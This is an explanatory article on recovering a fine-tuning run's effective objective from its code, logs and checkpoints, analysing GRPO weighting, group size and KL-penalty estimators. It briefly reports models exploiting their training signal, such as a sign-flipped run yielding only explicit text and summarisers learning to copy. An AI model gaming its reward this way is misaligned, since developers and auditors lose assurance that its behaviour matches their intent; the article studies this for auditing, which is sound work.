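# Recovering the objective of a training run from its code, logs and behaviour

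## What a training run optimises and what an auditor can see

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that can already write fluent text. Developers fine-tune a model to make it better at some task, change its manners, or make it refuse certain requests. They usually describe the purpose in a sentence or two, but that description is not part of the computation. During training, a program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) in response to the scores. The program can reward something its developers never had in mind, and several developers disclosed in 2026 that theirs had done so.

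An auditor of a run's objective tries to work out what the program favoured. The auditor might be a regulator, an outside evaluator or a colleague from another team. Some auditors have the code, some have training records, and some have only the finished model. How much they can conclude depends on what they have and how exact a conclusion they need.

### A small run on maths questions

Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, a manual page for one of the company's open-source training tools, opens with a script of about a dozen lines. The script fine-tunes Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct, a small model with half a billion parameters, on DeepMath-103K, a collection of maths questions. On eight GPUs the job takes about a day. The program repeats one cycle throughout:

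1. It picks a question and has the model write several answers, eight by default. Each answer is a *rollout*. The model answers differently on different tries, so it makes sense to treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a given question. The field's word for the model seen this way is *policy*.
2. A *grader* scores each rollout, and the score is the rollout's *reward*. One simple grader in the manual finds the text inside the answer's \boxed{} command (a common way to mark a final answer in mathematical typesetting) and compares it with a reference answer. An exact match earns 1 and anything else earns 0, so "0.5" earns nothing if the reference reads "1/2".
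3. The program turns rewards into *advantages*, which are the weights the rollouts will carry in the update. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation.
4. It changes the parameters so that answers with positive advantages become likelier and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

Suppose two of the eight answers are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to that update. The method is called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) because it standardises rewards within a group.

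The change in step 4 relies on a *gradient*, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises some quantity fastest. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, write the update as

θ ← θ + η · (1/M) · Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x)

Here θ stands for the parameters, x for the question, y₁ to y_M for the M sampled answers, Zᵢ for the advantage of answer i, and η for a small step size. ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that makes answer yᵢ more likely. RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* gives the same rule for one token (roughly, one word fragment) at a time, with the direction that makes the token more likely scaled by how good the token was.

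*Supervised fine-tuning* uses almost the same formula, but someone supplies the answers in advance and every weight is 1, so the model learns to imitate those answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes the answers itself and the grader's scores determine the weights. Davis and Recht point out that if neither the model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, training on correct answers cannot make progress, whatever the weights.

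Many runs also include a *KL penalty*. The program keeps a *reference model*, typically a copy of the model from before the run, and measures how far the policy has drifted from it using the Kullback-Leibler divergence. It then subtracts a multiple β of that divergence from what it maximises. The original GRPO formula includes this penalty, but Hugging Face sets β to zero by default, in which case the program never loads a reference model. The program also saves a *checkpoint*, a copy of the current parameters, every 500 steps by default.

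### Four meanings of "the objective"

People use the word "objective" for at least four things in a run like this.

- The *declared objective* is what the developers say the run optimises, whether in a paper, a regulatory filing or a system card (the document a laboratory publishes alongside a model). For the small run it might be "solve maths problems correctly".
- The *loss* is the formula in the code whose gradient the program computes. For the small run it is a sum over tokens, weighted by advantages and averaged in a particular way, with a minus sign because programs conventionally minimise.
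- The *effective objective* is a function, if one exists, whose gradient equals the *expected update*, meaning the average parameter change a training step makes over the random sampling of questions and answers. Loosely, it is the hill the run climbs. For GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards, Davis and Recht find that the hill is close to a rescaled version of the probability of answering correctly, and the rescaling changes how much each question counts.
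- The *learned goal* is whatever the trained model can be described as pursuing once training is over.

Recovering the objective of a run means recovering the effective objective. The developers have already stated the declared objective, and anyone with the code can read the loss. The learned goal matters a great deal for safety, but it is a property of the finished model, and two models trained on the same effective objective could learn different goals.

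All four can differ from one another, even in an ordinary run. Hugging Face's manual has a small example in which the code does not match the declared objective. The example mixes maths and programming problems, and the accompanying text explains that each kind has its own reward function. The dataset labels its programming problems "code", but the function that should reward them tests for the label "coding", so it returns no reward for any of them. A reader who trusted the explanation or the function's name would not notice.

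*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports a much more dramatic bug, which changed the finished model's behaviour. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Flipping the reward alone would normally produce gibberish, but with both flipped, the text stayed fluent. The instructions told human raters to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the model learned to write nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out when it had finished.

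The declared and effective objectives can differ even when the code has no bug. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how the company asked people to judge summaries and told them to ensure accuracy. Copying is a very safe way to be accurate, and the raters preferred sentences copied wholesale from the source text. The code correctly trained the models on these ratings, so the models learned to copy.

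An auditor can also misread the loss, even with the right formula. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) traces a tendency towards longer answers, especially wrong ones, to the GRPO update. A grader that checks only the final answer has no rule about length, and someone skimming the loss would probably summarise it as "maximise accuracy".

If the answer key in the maths run contains a few mistakes, the loss and the effective objective both favour the key's wrong answers on those questions, but the learned goal may not. The trained model might be best described as solving the problem properly, because that habit earned nearly all of its reward, and it would then give the correct answer where the key is wrong. It might equally be best described as guessing what the key contains. The two models look the same on questions where the key is correct.

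### The evidence

An auditor may have any of the following, and rarely has all of it.

- *Source code and configuration.* The configuration file alone may not describe the run: NVIDIA's *An In-depth Walkthrough of GRPO in NeMo RL* launches a maths run from such a file plus overrides typed on the command line. The version of the training library matters as well, because its defaults fill in whatever the script leaves out.
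- *The grader.* This may be a few lines of code, as in the maths run. It may also be another model, and then the auditor needs its weights and any prompt it receives.
- *The training data*, including reference answers and labels such as "code".
- *Scalar logs*, the running averages that a program prints every few steps.
- *Stored rollouts with their rewards.* These are the most direct evidence of what the grader favoured in practice. Hugging Face's tool does not log them unless the developer switches that on.
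- *Checkpoints and optimiser state.* The optimiser is the part of the program that converts gradients into parameter changes, and it carries memory from earlier steps. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, therefore count as a complete checkpoint one that holds the weights, the optimiser's running averages and step counters, the state of the random number generator, the position in the learning-rate schedule and the position in the data. With the weights alone, an auditor cannot reliably rerun the next step.
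- *The finished model*, either as weights or only through an interface that answers questions.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers routinely keep much of this: a configuration sufficient to reproduce the run, the lineage of each released checkpoint, the evaluations that justified its release, and the approvals along the way.

A typical log is thinner than one might expect. In May 2025 a user of Hugging Face's tool posted one in a forum thread, *Huggingface trl GRPO loss is always zero*. The user was training a model to give hints to a database about how to run a query, with one reward for writing hints in a usable format and another for the quality of the resulting query plan. The first line of the log contains these values:

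| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Loss | 0.0 |
| Size of the gradient | 0.098 |
| Learning rate | 0.0000098 |
| Average answer length | 242 tokens |
| Average format reward | 1.0 |
| Average hint reward | 0.686 |
| Average total reward | 1.686 |
| Standard deviation of reward | 0.530 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0.00043 |

The user asked whether a loss of zero meant that the model was not learning, but the model was learning. Advantages within a group sum to zero, so the reward part of the loss is zero by construction, although its gradient is not. The rest of the loss is β times the KL divergence. A reply in the thread checked this by multiplying the last logged KL value, 0.00055, by the default β of 0.04. The result, 0.000022, is almost exactly the average loss that the program printed at the end.

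An auditor can also infer from that line that only the hint reward influenced the update at that stage of the run. The format reward is at most 1, so an average of exactly 1.0 means that every answer received it, and a reward that every answer receives cancels out when the program subtracts the group average. The log doesn't show which hints scored well, and neither does the script, which looks up each query plan's score in a separate file. An auditor with all of the code but none of the data could not tell which hints the run rewarded.

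The thread also shows why the evidence should include library versions. The user's script never sets β, the weight on the KL penalty. The default was 0.04 in the version installed at the time but is zero in the current manual, so the same script would now run with no KL penalty.

Other tools log much the same things. RLinf's *Training Metrics*, for instance, lists the loss, the gradient size, the learning rate, an approximate KL divergence and the policy's entropy (how varied its answers are). These metrics help detect when a run has become unstable, but they are averages, so they don't show which features of an answer earned the reward.

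OPEN-1B, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, is at the other extreme. In *OPEN-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) released the model with its full training data and code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and a tool that replays any single step and checks that the result matches bit for bit. Following a published recipe exactly usually still produces slightly different weights, because computers round after each addition and different hardware adds in different orders. Removing that variation made training about five times slower than with standard software. The run was pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, so there is no grader to examine.

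Replaying a step can establish that the developers ran the computation they described. Xia and colleagues stress that a finished model and a plausible loss curve do not establish this. What the computation favours is a separate question. Every step would have matched if an auditor had replayed the run with the flipped sign.

### How exact the answer has to be

Suppose the auditor of the maths run has every advantage value and every checkpoint but neither the grader nor the raw rewards. The grader might have given 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, or it might have given 5 and 3. With two right answers out of eight, the 5/3 grader produces an average of 3.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.87, so the advantages are 1.5/0.87 and −0.5/0.87, or about +1.73 and −0.58. The 1/0 grader produces the same advantages, and therefore the same updates and checkpoints, so the auditor cannot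 tell from this evidence which grader was used.

The evidence still rules out a grader that rewarded wrong answers, because that would have reversed every sign. It *identifies* the reward *up to* a positive rescaling and a constant shift, meaning that it determines everything about the reward except those changes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the general definition. Evidence determines a reward up to a set of transformations if two rewards produce the same evidence exactly when some transformation in the set turns one into the other. The set depends on the evidence, so an auditor with the stored rewards can immediately distinguish the 5/3 grader from the 1/0 grader, while an auditor with only the finished model may face a much larger set.

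Skalse and Abate observe that identifying a reward uniquely is often unnecessary, because all the rewards that fit the evidence may lead to the same result in the application at hand. Similarly, an auditor can answer a question if the answer is the same under every reward still consistent with the evidence. For example, the auditor can tell that right answers earned more than wrong ones, because this is true under both graders. The auditor can't tell whether wrong answers earned anything at all, but in this case that is harmless because the model would have come out identical either way.

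Most questions that a regulator or a safety team would want to ask are modest, such as whether the run rewarded flattery, copying or hiding mistakes. To tell whether a property was rewarded, an auditor needs to know whether the updates favoured answers with the property over otherwise similar answers without it. The auditor doesn't need to know the exact size of the reward. The word "rewarded" needs some care, since the updates may favour a property that the grader ignores, as with length in GRPO.

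*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes TRACE, a method that uses no code, logs or training data and never queries the model. It compares the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of a trusted copy from before the fine-tuning, and scores whether the change resembles changes from training towards compliance with harmful requests. Its best-performing design separated harmful from matched non-harmful fine-tuning with a score of 0.991, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. TRACE needs a bank of reference checkpoints, each fine-tuned for a single known purpose, and can test only for what the bank covers, so an auditor looking for training towards flattery would presumably have to build another bank.

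## Reading the objective from how samples are weighted

An auditor with the training code can find the few lines that turn rewards into advantages. When the grader only marks answers right or wrong, those lines and the group size are nearly enough to work out the effective objective. Davis and Recht give a short derivation that leaves out the KL penalty, clipping (a limit on how far one batch can move the policy) and averaging over answer length. Each of these can change the result.

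Let p be the probability that the grader marks the model's answer to a given question as right. Davis and Recht show that the run performs gradient ascent on the average of h(p) over questions, where h is an increasing function that depends on the sample weights. The weights therefore determine how much progress on one question counts relative to progress on another. An auditor can't learn from them which answers count as right, because that depends on the grader.

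### From weights to h

For a question x with M answers yᵢ, the average update is the expected value of (1/M) · Σᵢ Zᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x), where Zᵢ is the weight of answer yᵢ. Suppose this weight depends only on whether the answer is right and how many of the other M − 1 answers are right. Let b_s be the weight of a right answer, and a_s the weight of a wrong one, when s of the others are right. GRPO meets this condition when rewards are 0 or 1, because the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards then depend only on the number of right answers.

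1. *Hold the other answers fixed.* Pick one answer and suppose that exactly s of the others are right. The model samples its answers independently, so this carries no information about the chosen answer. Its weight is b_s if it is right and a_s if it is wrong.
2. *Average over the chosen answer.* Each possible answer y contributes its probability π(y | x), times its weight, times ∇ log π(y | x). By ordinary calculus π ∇ log π = ∇π, so the right answers together contribute b_s ∇p. The wrong answers contribute a_s ∇(1 − p), which is −a_s ∇p. The total is (b_s − a_s) ∇p.
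3. *Average over the other answers.* The number of right answers among the other M − 1 follows a binomial distribution. The expected update is therefore h′(p) ∇p, where

h′(p) = Σₛ (b_s − a_s) · C(M−1, s) · pˢ · (1−p)^(M−1−s)

Here s runs from 0 to M − 1, and C(M−1, s) is the number of ways to choose s answers out of M − 1. By the chain rule, h′(p) ∇p is the gradient of h(p), so the auditor can find the effective objective of any weighting rule of this kind by integrating h′.

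In practice h′ is more useful than h because it lets us compare gains in p across questions. If h′ is 10 on one question and 2 on another, raising p by one percentage point on the first counts as much as raising it by five points on the second.

The formula depends only on the gap b_s − a_s, so adding the same amount to both weights doesn't change the average update, though it does change the individual updates and usually how noisy they are. Several weighting rules therefore share one objective, and knowing h isn't enough to tell which of them the developers used. Zheng (2026), in *RL2ML*, gives a separate proof of the formula for rules that put weight only on right answers, and then gives an example of two rules with the same average update but different amounts of noise.

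The formula also limits which objectives a small group can produce. h′ is a polynomial in p of degree at most M − 1, so with groups of two it must be a straight line, regardless of what the developers intended. Davis and Recht show how to approximate a chosen objective. A developer who wants a particular smooth h can set the gap b_s − a_s to h′(s/(M−1)), and the run's actual objective approaches h as groups grow.

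### REINFORCE, rejection sampling and GRPO

*REINFORCE* (Williams, 1992) gives each right answer a weight of 1 and each wrong answer a weight of 0. The gap between the weights is 1 for every s, and the binomial probabilities sum to 1, so h′(p) = 1 and h(p) = p. The run therefore maximises the average probability of a right answer, which is probably what most people take "trained for accuracy" to mean.

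*Rejection sampling* throws away the wrong answers and averages over the right ones. If s of the other answers are right, a right answer gets a share of 1/(s+1), which in the notation above means b_s = M/(s+1) and a_s = 0. The sum then simplifies to

h′(p) = (1 − (1−p)^M) / p

As M grows, (1−p)^M shrinks to zero, so h′ approaches 1/p and h approaches log p. A program can also target log p exactly by sampling until it has collected a fixed number of correct answers.

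Suppose a fraction q of the answers in a GRPO group is right. The standard deviation is √(q(1−q)), so right answers get a weight of √((1−q)/q) and wrong answers get −√(q/(1−q)). In a very large group q is almost equal to p, and the difference between the two weights is 1/√(p(1−p)), which is the derivative of 2 arcsin √p. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) identifies 2 arcsin √p as the variance-stabilising transform for proportions, which makes a measured proportion about equally noisy at every value of p. Davis and Recht say they aren't sure why it would be a good scale for training, and they see no reason to prefer any h to plain p.

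| Rule | h(p) | h′ at p = 0.1 | h′ at p = 0.5 | h′ at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | p | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, very large groups | log p | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 2 arcsin √p | 3.33 | 2 | 3.33 |
| GRPO, but dividing by the variance | log(p/(1−p)) | 11.1 | 4 | 11.1 |

Progress on a question that the model gets right one time in ten counts as much under REINFORCE as progress on one it gets right half the time. It counts five times as much under log p and 1.67 times as much under idealised GRPO. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which derives the same weights, points out that GRPO's weight rises again as p approaches 1, as the last column shows, so the run puts extra emphasis on questions that the model already answers well. The paper conjectures that this contributes to a loss of variety in the model's answers when a dataset contains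 many easy questions.

### How group size changes the objective

Training runs use finite groups, so the auditor has to put the actual weights for the run's group size into the formula. Hugging Face's default group size is eight, and *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) gives 64 for DeepSeekMath, the model for which GRPO was invented. GRPO programs add a small constant ε to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero. The numbers below take ε as negligible; if it were large, h would move back towards plain p.

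In a group of two, if both answers get the same mark, both advantages are zero. If one is right and the other wrong, the mean and standard deviation are both ½, so the advantages are +1 and −1. That gives b₀ = 1, a₀ = 0, b₁ = 0 and a₁ = −1. Both gaps are 1, so h′(p) = 1 for every p, and GRPO with groups of two has the same effective objective as REINFORCE. The average updates are the same, although individual updates differ. For example, two right answers change the model under REINFORCE but not under GRPO.

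In a group of four the weights are:

| Right answers among the other three | Weight if right | Weight if wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.732 | 0 | 1.732 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.577 | 1.577 |
| 2 | 0.577 | −1 | 1.577 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.732 | 1.732 |

At p = 0.1 the four rows have probabilities 0.729, 0.243, 0.027 and 0.001, and the average gap is about 1.69. At p = 0.5 the probabilities are 0.125, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.125, and the average is about 1.62. The same calculation for larger groups gives:

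| Group size | h′ at p = 0.1 | h′ at p = 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.69 | 1.62 | 1.05 |
| 8 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.25 | 1.98 | 1.64 |
| Limit | 3.33 | 2.00 | 1.67 |

So the objective of a run with the default group size differs noticeably from the arcsine objective, and a run with groups of four has almost none of the arcsine objective's extra emphasis on hard questions. An auditor who doesn't know the group size, perhaps because the script left it to a library default, can't tell which row applies.

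Developers usually treat group size as a trade-off between noise and compute. *Comparative Analysis* compares groups of two, four and eight on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and attributes the larger groups' smoother curves to better estimates of the mean and standard deviation. That explanation is reasonable, but if rewards are right-or-wrong, the three runs also have different objectives, so a difference in their final results could come from either the estimates or the objectives.

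The dependence on group size comes from dividing by the standard deviation. If the program only subtracts the mean, the gap is 1 − 1/M for every s, and the group size changes only the length of the steps. To compute the standard deviation, some programs divide the sum of squares by M and others by M − 1, but this choice only rescales h′ by a constant. *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) works through both conventions for two samples, where the advantages are ±1 with M and about ±0.71 with M − 1.

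Rejection sampling also depends on group size. At p = 0.1, its h′ is 1.9 in pairs and 5.70 in groups of eight, and it approaches 10 as the group size goes to infinity. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* presents this dependence as an advantage of its method, MaxRL, whose objective gets closer to log p as developers sample more answers per question. MaxRL is rejection sampling with a baseline (the group's average gradient) subtracted to reduce noise.

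The MaxRL paper's code also contains a single condition that slightly changes the objective and that an auditor could easily miss. The program skips any group with no right answers, so it omits the baseline that the theory would subtract there. This changes the exponent in the formula from M to M − 1. With groups of eight, h′ at p = 0.1 is then 5.22 instead of 5.70.

### When the choice of h matters

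If the dataset had a single question, the choice of h would affect only the size of the training steps, because every increasing function of p is highest where p is highest and the gradients all point the same way. The choice also doesn't affect the final result if the model can reach p = 1 on every question at once, because every h is then at its maximum. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) makes this point about a relative of the arcsine objective, which has the same optimum as the reward it replaces, though training may take a different path there.

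Real models use the same parameters for every question, so getting better at one can make them worse at another. *Beyond Sharpening* (Fan, 2026) describes a simple case in which the model can't tell a class of questions apart. For 70% of them, the usual method works and the answer is A. The other 30% contain a subtle catch that makes the answer B. The model has to give A with the same probability q on all of them, and B otherwise, so the run maximises 0.7 h(q) + 0.3 h(1 − q).

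- Under REINFORCE this is a straight line that rises with q, and the best q is 1.
- Under log p the best q is 0.7.
- Under GRPO the best q is 1. Its h′ has the same value at q and at 1 − q, so the slope is 0.4 h′(q), which is positive everywhere. This holds for every group size.
- Under rejection sampling the best q is 1 in pairs, about 0.80 in groups of four, and about 0.71 in groups of eight.

GRPO trains the model to always choose A, as REINFORCE does, even though its weight on hard questions lies between those of REINFORCE and log p. Whether this is bad depends on how people will use the model. With q = 1, the model is right 70% of the time but can never answer the questions with a catch. With q = 0.7, it is right only 58% of the time, but a user who can check answers and try again will eventually get a right answer to every question.

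Fan also simulated this situation with a toy model that chooses among five candidate answers and has no features that could separate the questions. Before training, the model produced at least one right answer in sixteen tries on 81.7% of test questions. This fell to 64.5% with GRPO and to 71.8% with MaxRL using groups of eight. On the questions where a wrong answer was most likely before training, GRPO always pushed the right answer's probability below 1%, and MaxRL did so on 59% of them.

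Questions can compete even when they are distinguishable. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) constructs an easy question with p ≈ 0.86 and a hard one with p ≈ 0.10 whose gradients point in almost opposite directions. The objective in this example is pass@10, the probability that at least one of ten answers is right, so h(p) = 1 − (1−p)¹⁰. The derivative h′(p) is about 3.9 on the hard question and about 0.0000002 on the easy one, so the update follows the hard question almost exclusively. A step that raises pass@10 therefore lowers the average probability that a single answer is right.

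The choice of objective also matters when training stops early, because objectives with the same optimum can approach it at different speeds. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* reports training a 360-million-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for up to 50 passes through the data. GRPO and a method that only subtracts an average (so h(p) = p) reached their best single-answer accuracy after about 10 passes. MaxRL started more slowly, overtook them at around 30 passes and was still improving at the end. A team that stopped after 10 passes would have ranked MaxRL below the other two. The difference was larger in the paper's image-classification experiment, where REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from a low starting success rate, even with many samples per image, while training on log p improved steadily.

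A change in h may not fully explain a difference between two runs, though. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) compares runs with and without division by the standard deviation on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. With the division, the final average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.60 instead of 0.85, while a model twice the size did slightly better (0.86 against 0.84). Most of the training used groups of four. If the rewards were purely right-or-wrong, h′ is nearly flat at that group size, so the change of emphasis between questions seems too small to explain a drop of 25 points. The division also makes the average gradient more than twice as large. Zheng warns that, at a fixed learning rate, a comparison of two objectives is partly a comparison of two step sizes, and proposes equalising the length of the updates first. Even then, the best h depends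 on how success is measured, how easily each question's p changes, and how noisy the updates are.

### Other accounts of GRPO

Several analyses reach GRPO's objective in other ways. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studies how success rates change over repeated rounds of training. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, look for policies that further training would leave unchanged. Fan asks what any objective that depends only on p will favour. Their main results all leave out clipping, as Davis and Recht's does, but their other assumptions differ.

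| Account | Rewards | Group size | KL penalty | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and Recht | Right or wrong | Any, exactly | No | The average update |
| Mroueh | Right or wrong | Uses the true mean and variance | Yes | A series of policies, each the exact optimum of its round |
| Vojnovic and Yun | Any numbers | Pairs and the large-group limit | Yes | Policies that another round would not change |
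| Fan | Right or wrong, with distinct final answers | Large-group limit for GRPO | No | How the objective treats competing answers |

The published analyses agree where they overlap. Mroueh writes GRPO as a contrast between right answers, with weight √((1−p)/p), and wrong answers, with weight √(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.1 these weights are 3 and 0.33, which add up to the 3.33 in the table of h′ values. Vojnovic and Yun find that in very large groups GRPO maximises the expected reward divided by its standard deviation under the policy that wrote the answers. For right-or-wrong rewards, this has the gradient ∇p/√(p(1−p)). For groups of two, they find that the advantage is the sign of the difference between the two rewards, which again gives h′ = 1 when rewards are right-or-wrong. They also find the factor of 1 − 1/M when the program subtracts the mean and doesn't rescale.

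Vojnovic and Yun's result for pairs also covers graders that give partial credit, which the h(p) derivation doesn't. If a grader gives scores of 0, 0.9 and 1, a pair scored 0.9 and 1 gets the same advantages as a pair scored 0 and 1. The run favours answers according to how often they outscore another answer, regardless of the margin. In a run with groups of two, an auditor would therefore be wrong to assume from the grader's code that near-misses earn nearly full credit.

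The accounts part ways on where training ends up. Mroueh assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, and gets the recursion

pₙ = 1 / (1 + ((1−p₀)/p₀) · exp(−1/(β√(pₙ₋₁(1−pₙ₋₁)))))

where p₀ is the reference model's success rate, β is the weight of the KL penalty, and a small stabilising constant is left out. With p₀ = 0.1 and β = 1, the success rate goes to 0.76, then 0.53, then 0.45, and settles there. Vojnovic and Yun's large-group formula, with the same p₀ and β, gives a resting point of about 0.59. The discrepancy comes from the penalty. Mroueh uses the KL divergence itself, whereas Vojnovic and Yun use the estimate of it that appears in GRPO's published formula, and the two have different gradients.

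The claim that h is irrelevant when there is only one question holds only if the objective has no penalty. Otherwise, h′ sets the strength of the reward relative to the penalty, so h affects the final policy. The effect can be small. For a question with two possible answers, Vojnovic and Yun show that the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1 − β when samples are compared in pairs and at least 1/(1+β²) in large groups. At β = 0.04, formerly Hugging Face's default, those bounds are 96% and 99.8%.

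Mroueh's theory assumes that training can set the model's behaviour on each question independently, which the paper's own experiment suggests is a large simplification. The run used β = 0.1, at which the recursion predicts a success rate of almost 1 on every question except those the starting model very rarely gets right. But after one pass through GSM8K, a half-billion-parameter model's average success rate on test questions had risen from 21% to 37.5%. Mroueh reports that the success rates of some individual questions converged or oscillated much as the recursion predicts, and that questions with a starting rate of zero barely moved. The recursion therefore seems more useful for describing how success rates change on single questions than for predicting the final success rate of a real run.

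Fan's account explains why GRPO and log p gave such different results in the example with answers A and B. Fan proves that any increasing objective h(p) splits into two parts. The first is a *strictly proper scoring rule*, a score whose expected value is highest when the model gives each answer exactly as often as that answer is correct. On its own it would lead to q = 0.7. The second part rewards each answer by q · h′(q), where q is the answer's current probability, regardless of which answer is correct. This reward is q for REINFORCE and √(q/(1−q)) for idealised GRPO, so both give bigger rewards to answers that are already common. For log p the reward is always 1, which has no effect. When there are at least three possible answers, log p is the only increasing h (up to scale and a constant) for which the second part has no effect.

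GRPO doesn't reward common wrong answers as such. On a single question, the two parts add up to h(p) again, so wrong answers gain nothing. Fan acknowledges that the conflict appears only among questions that the model can't tell apart. Fan also describes GRPO's extra reward as growing without limit as q approaches 1, but that comes from the large-group formula. In groups of eight, the finite-group version of q · h′(q) never exceeds about 2.65.

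Fan's measurements on a real model fit this account but are a weak test of it. A 1.5-billion-parameter model went through 150 steps of GRPO with groups of eight. Its single-answer accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, rose from 38.8% to 51.4%, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in sixteen tries stayed at 83.6%. The share of errors in which the right answer appeared but was outnumbered by a wrong one rose slightly, from 15.6 to 16.8 percentage points. These figures compare one model before and after training with a single objective. Showing that h caused the changes would require a second run with a different h and everything else held fixed, which Fan has so far done only in simulation.

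## How penalties, averaging and clipping change the objective

The h(p) formula leaves out KL penalties, averaging over tokens and clipping. Their effect on the effective objective may not be visible in the logs, because a program logs a term's value but updates the model with the term's gradient, and two terms can have the same average value but different average gradients.

This happens because the policy enters the calculation in two places. It determines how likely the model is to write each answer y, and it usually also appears in the formula f(y) that the program evaluates on that answer. The gradient of the average therefore has two parts:

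∇E[f(y)] = E[∇f(y)] + E[f(y) ∇log π(y)]

The answers are fixed text by the time the program computes gradients. If the developer puts f in the loss, the program computes only the first part. If the developer adds f to the reward, the program treats f as a plain number and computes only the second part.

### Three estimates of one divergence

Developers usually intend the penalty to be the *reverse KL*, KL(π‖π_ref), which is the average of log(π/π_ref) over the model's own answers. Nobody can sum over every possible answer, so programs estimate it from samples. Write ℓ for log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The usual estimates are:

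- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ½ℓ²
- k3 = e^(−ℓ) − 1 + ℓ

Both k1 and k3 average to exactly the reverse KL, because e^(−ℓ) is π_ref/π, which averages 1 over the model's answers. The average of k2 differs slightly from the reverse KL.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, work out what happens when a developer puts each KL estimator in the loss. The reference model is fixed, so the log-ratio ℓ = log(π/π_ref) has gradient ∇ℓ = ∇log π.

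1. *k1.* The gradient is ∇log π. Its average is Σ π∇log π = Σ ∇π, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The term adds noise and no penalty.
2. *k2.* The gradient is ℓ∇log π. Differentiating the reverse KL directly gives Σ ℓ∇π + Σ π∇log π, and the second sum is zero, so k2 has exactly the intended gradient.
3. *k3.* The gradient is (1 − π_ref/π)∇log π. The 1 averages to nothing, which leaves −Σ π_ref∇log π. This is the gradient of the *forward KL*, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's answers instead.

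Tang and Munos, who use the names "forward" and "reverse" the other way round, point out that k3's penalty is an accident, because it comes entirely from the e^(−ℓ) − 1 part, which is there to reduce noise in the estimate. Doubling that part would double the penalty but leave the average logged value unchanged.

k1 works properly in the reward. There the program multiplies the number ℓ by ∇log π, which is the same as k2's gradient in the loss. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Nathan Lambert's textbook, describes subtracting the penalty from the reward as the standard arrangement, and putting it in the loss as GRPO's.

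Suppose the model answers A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, and the reference model gives each answer probability 0.5. A single number z (a *logit*) sets the model's probabilities, with P(A) = 1/(1+e^(−z)). As z increases from its current value, log P(A) initially rises at a rate of 0.2 per unit of z and log P(B) falls at a rate of 0.8.

| | On answer A | On answer B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
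| Value of k1 | 0.470 | −0.916 | 0.193 |
| Value of k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.172 |
| Value of k3 | 0.095 | 0.584 | 0.193 |
| Gradient of k1 in the loss | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 |
| Gradient of k2 in the loss | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 |
| Gradient of k3 in the loss | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 |

The true KL is 0.193 and its true gradient is 0.222. Runs with k1 or k3 in the loss would log the same average KL here, but the k1 run would have no penalty and the k3 run would have one that is 35% too strong. With k2 in the loss, the update would be correct even though the logged KL would be wrong.

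k3 in the reward is worse. The two parts of its gradient must add up to 0.222, and the part in the loss is 0.300, so the part in the reward is −0.078. The sign is wrong, and the "penalty" pushes the model further from the reference. With two answers and an even reference, this happens wherever the model starts, unless it already matches the reference.

The error from using k3 in the loss grows as the model moves away from the reference model. At P(A) = 0.55, k3 gives a gradient of 0.0500 instead of the intended 0.0497, but at P(A) = 0.99 it gives 0.49 instead of 0.045. In the database-hint run described earlier, the logged KL was 0.00043, so the choice between k2 and k3 would hardly have mattered.

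The choice of penalty can greatly change where training ends. If A gets a reward of 1 and B gets 0, and the run maximises average reward minus 0.1 times the penalty, the intended penalty leaves B with a probability of about 0.005%, while the k3 penalty leaves it with about 4.8%, roughly a thousand times as much. This is also why Mroueh's resting point for GRPO differed from Vojnovic and Yun's.

There is a one-line repair. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, multiply k3 by a factor that always equals 1:

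`torch.exp(logp - logp.detach())`

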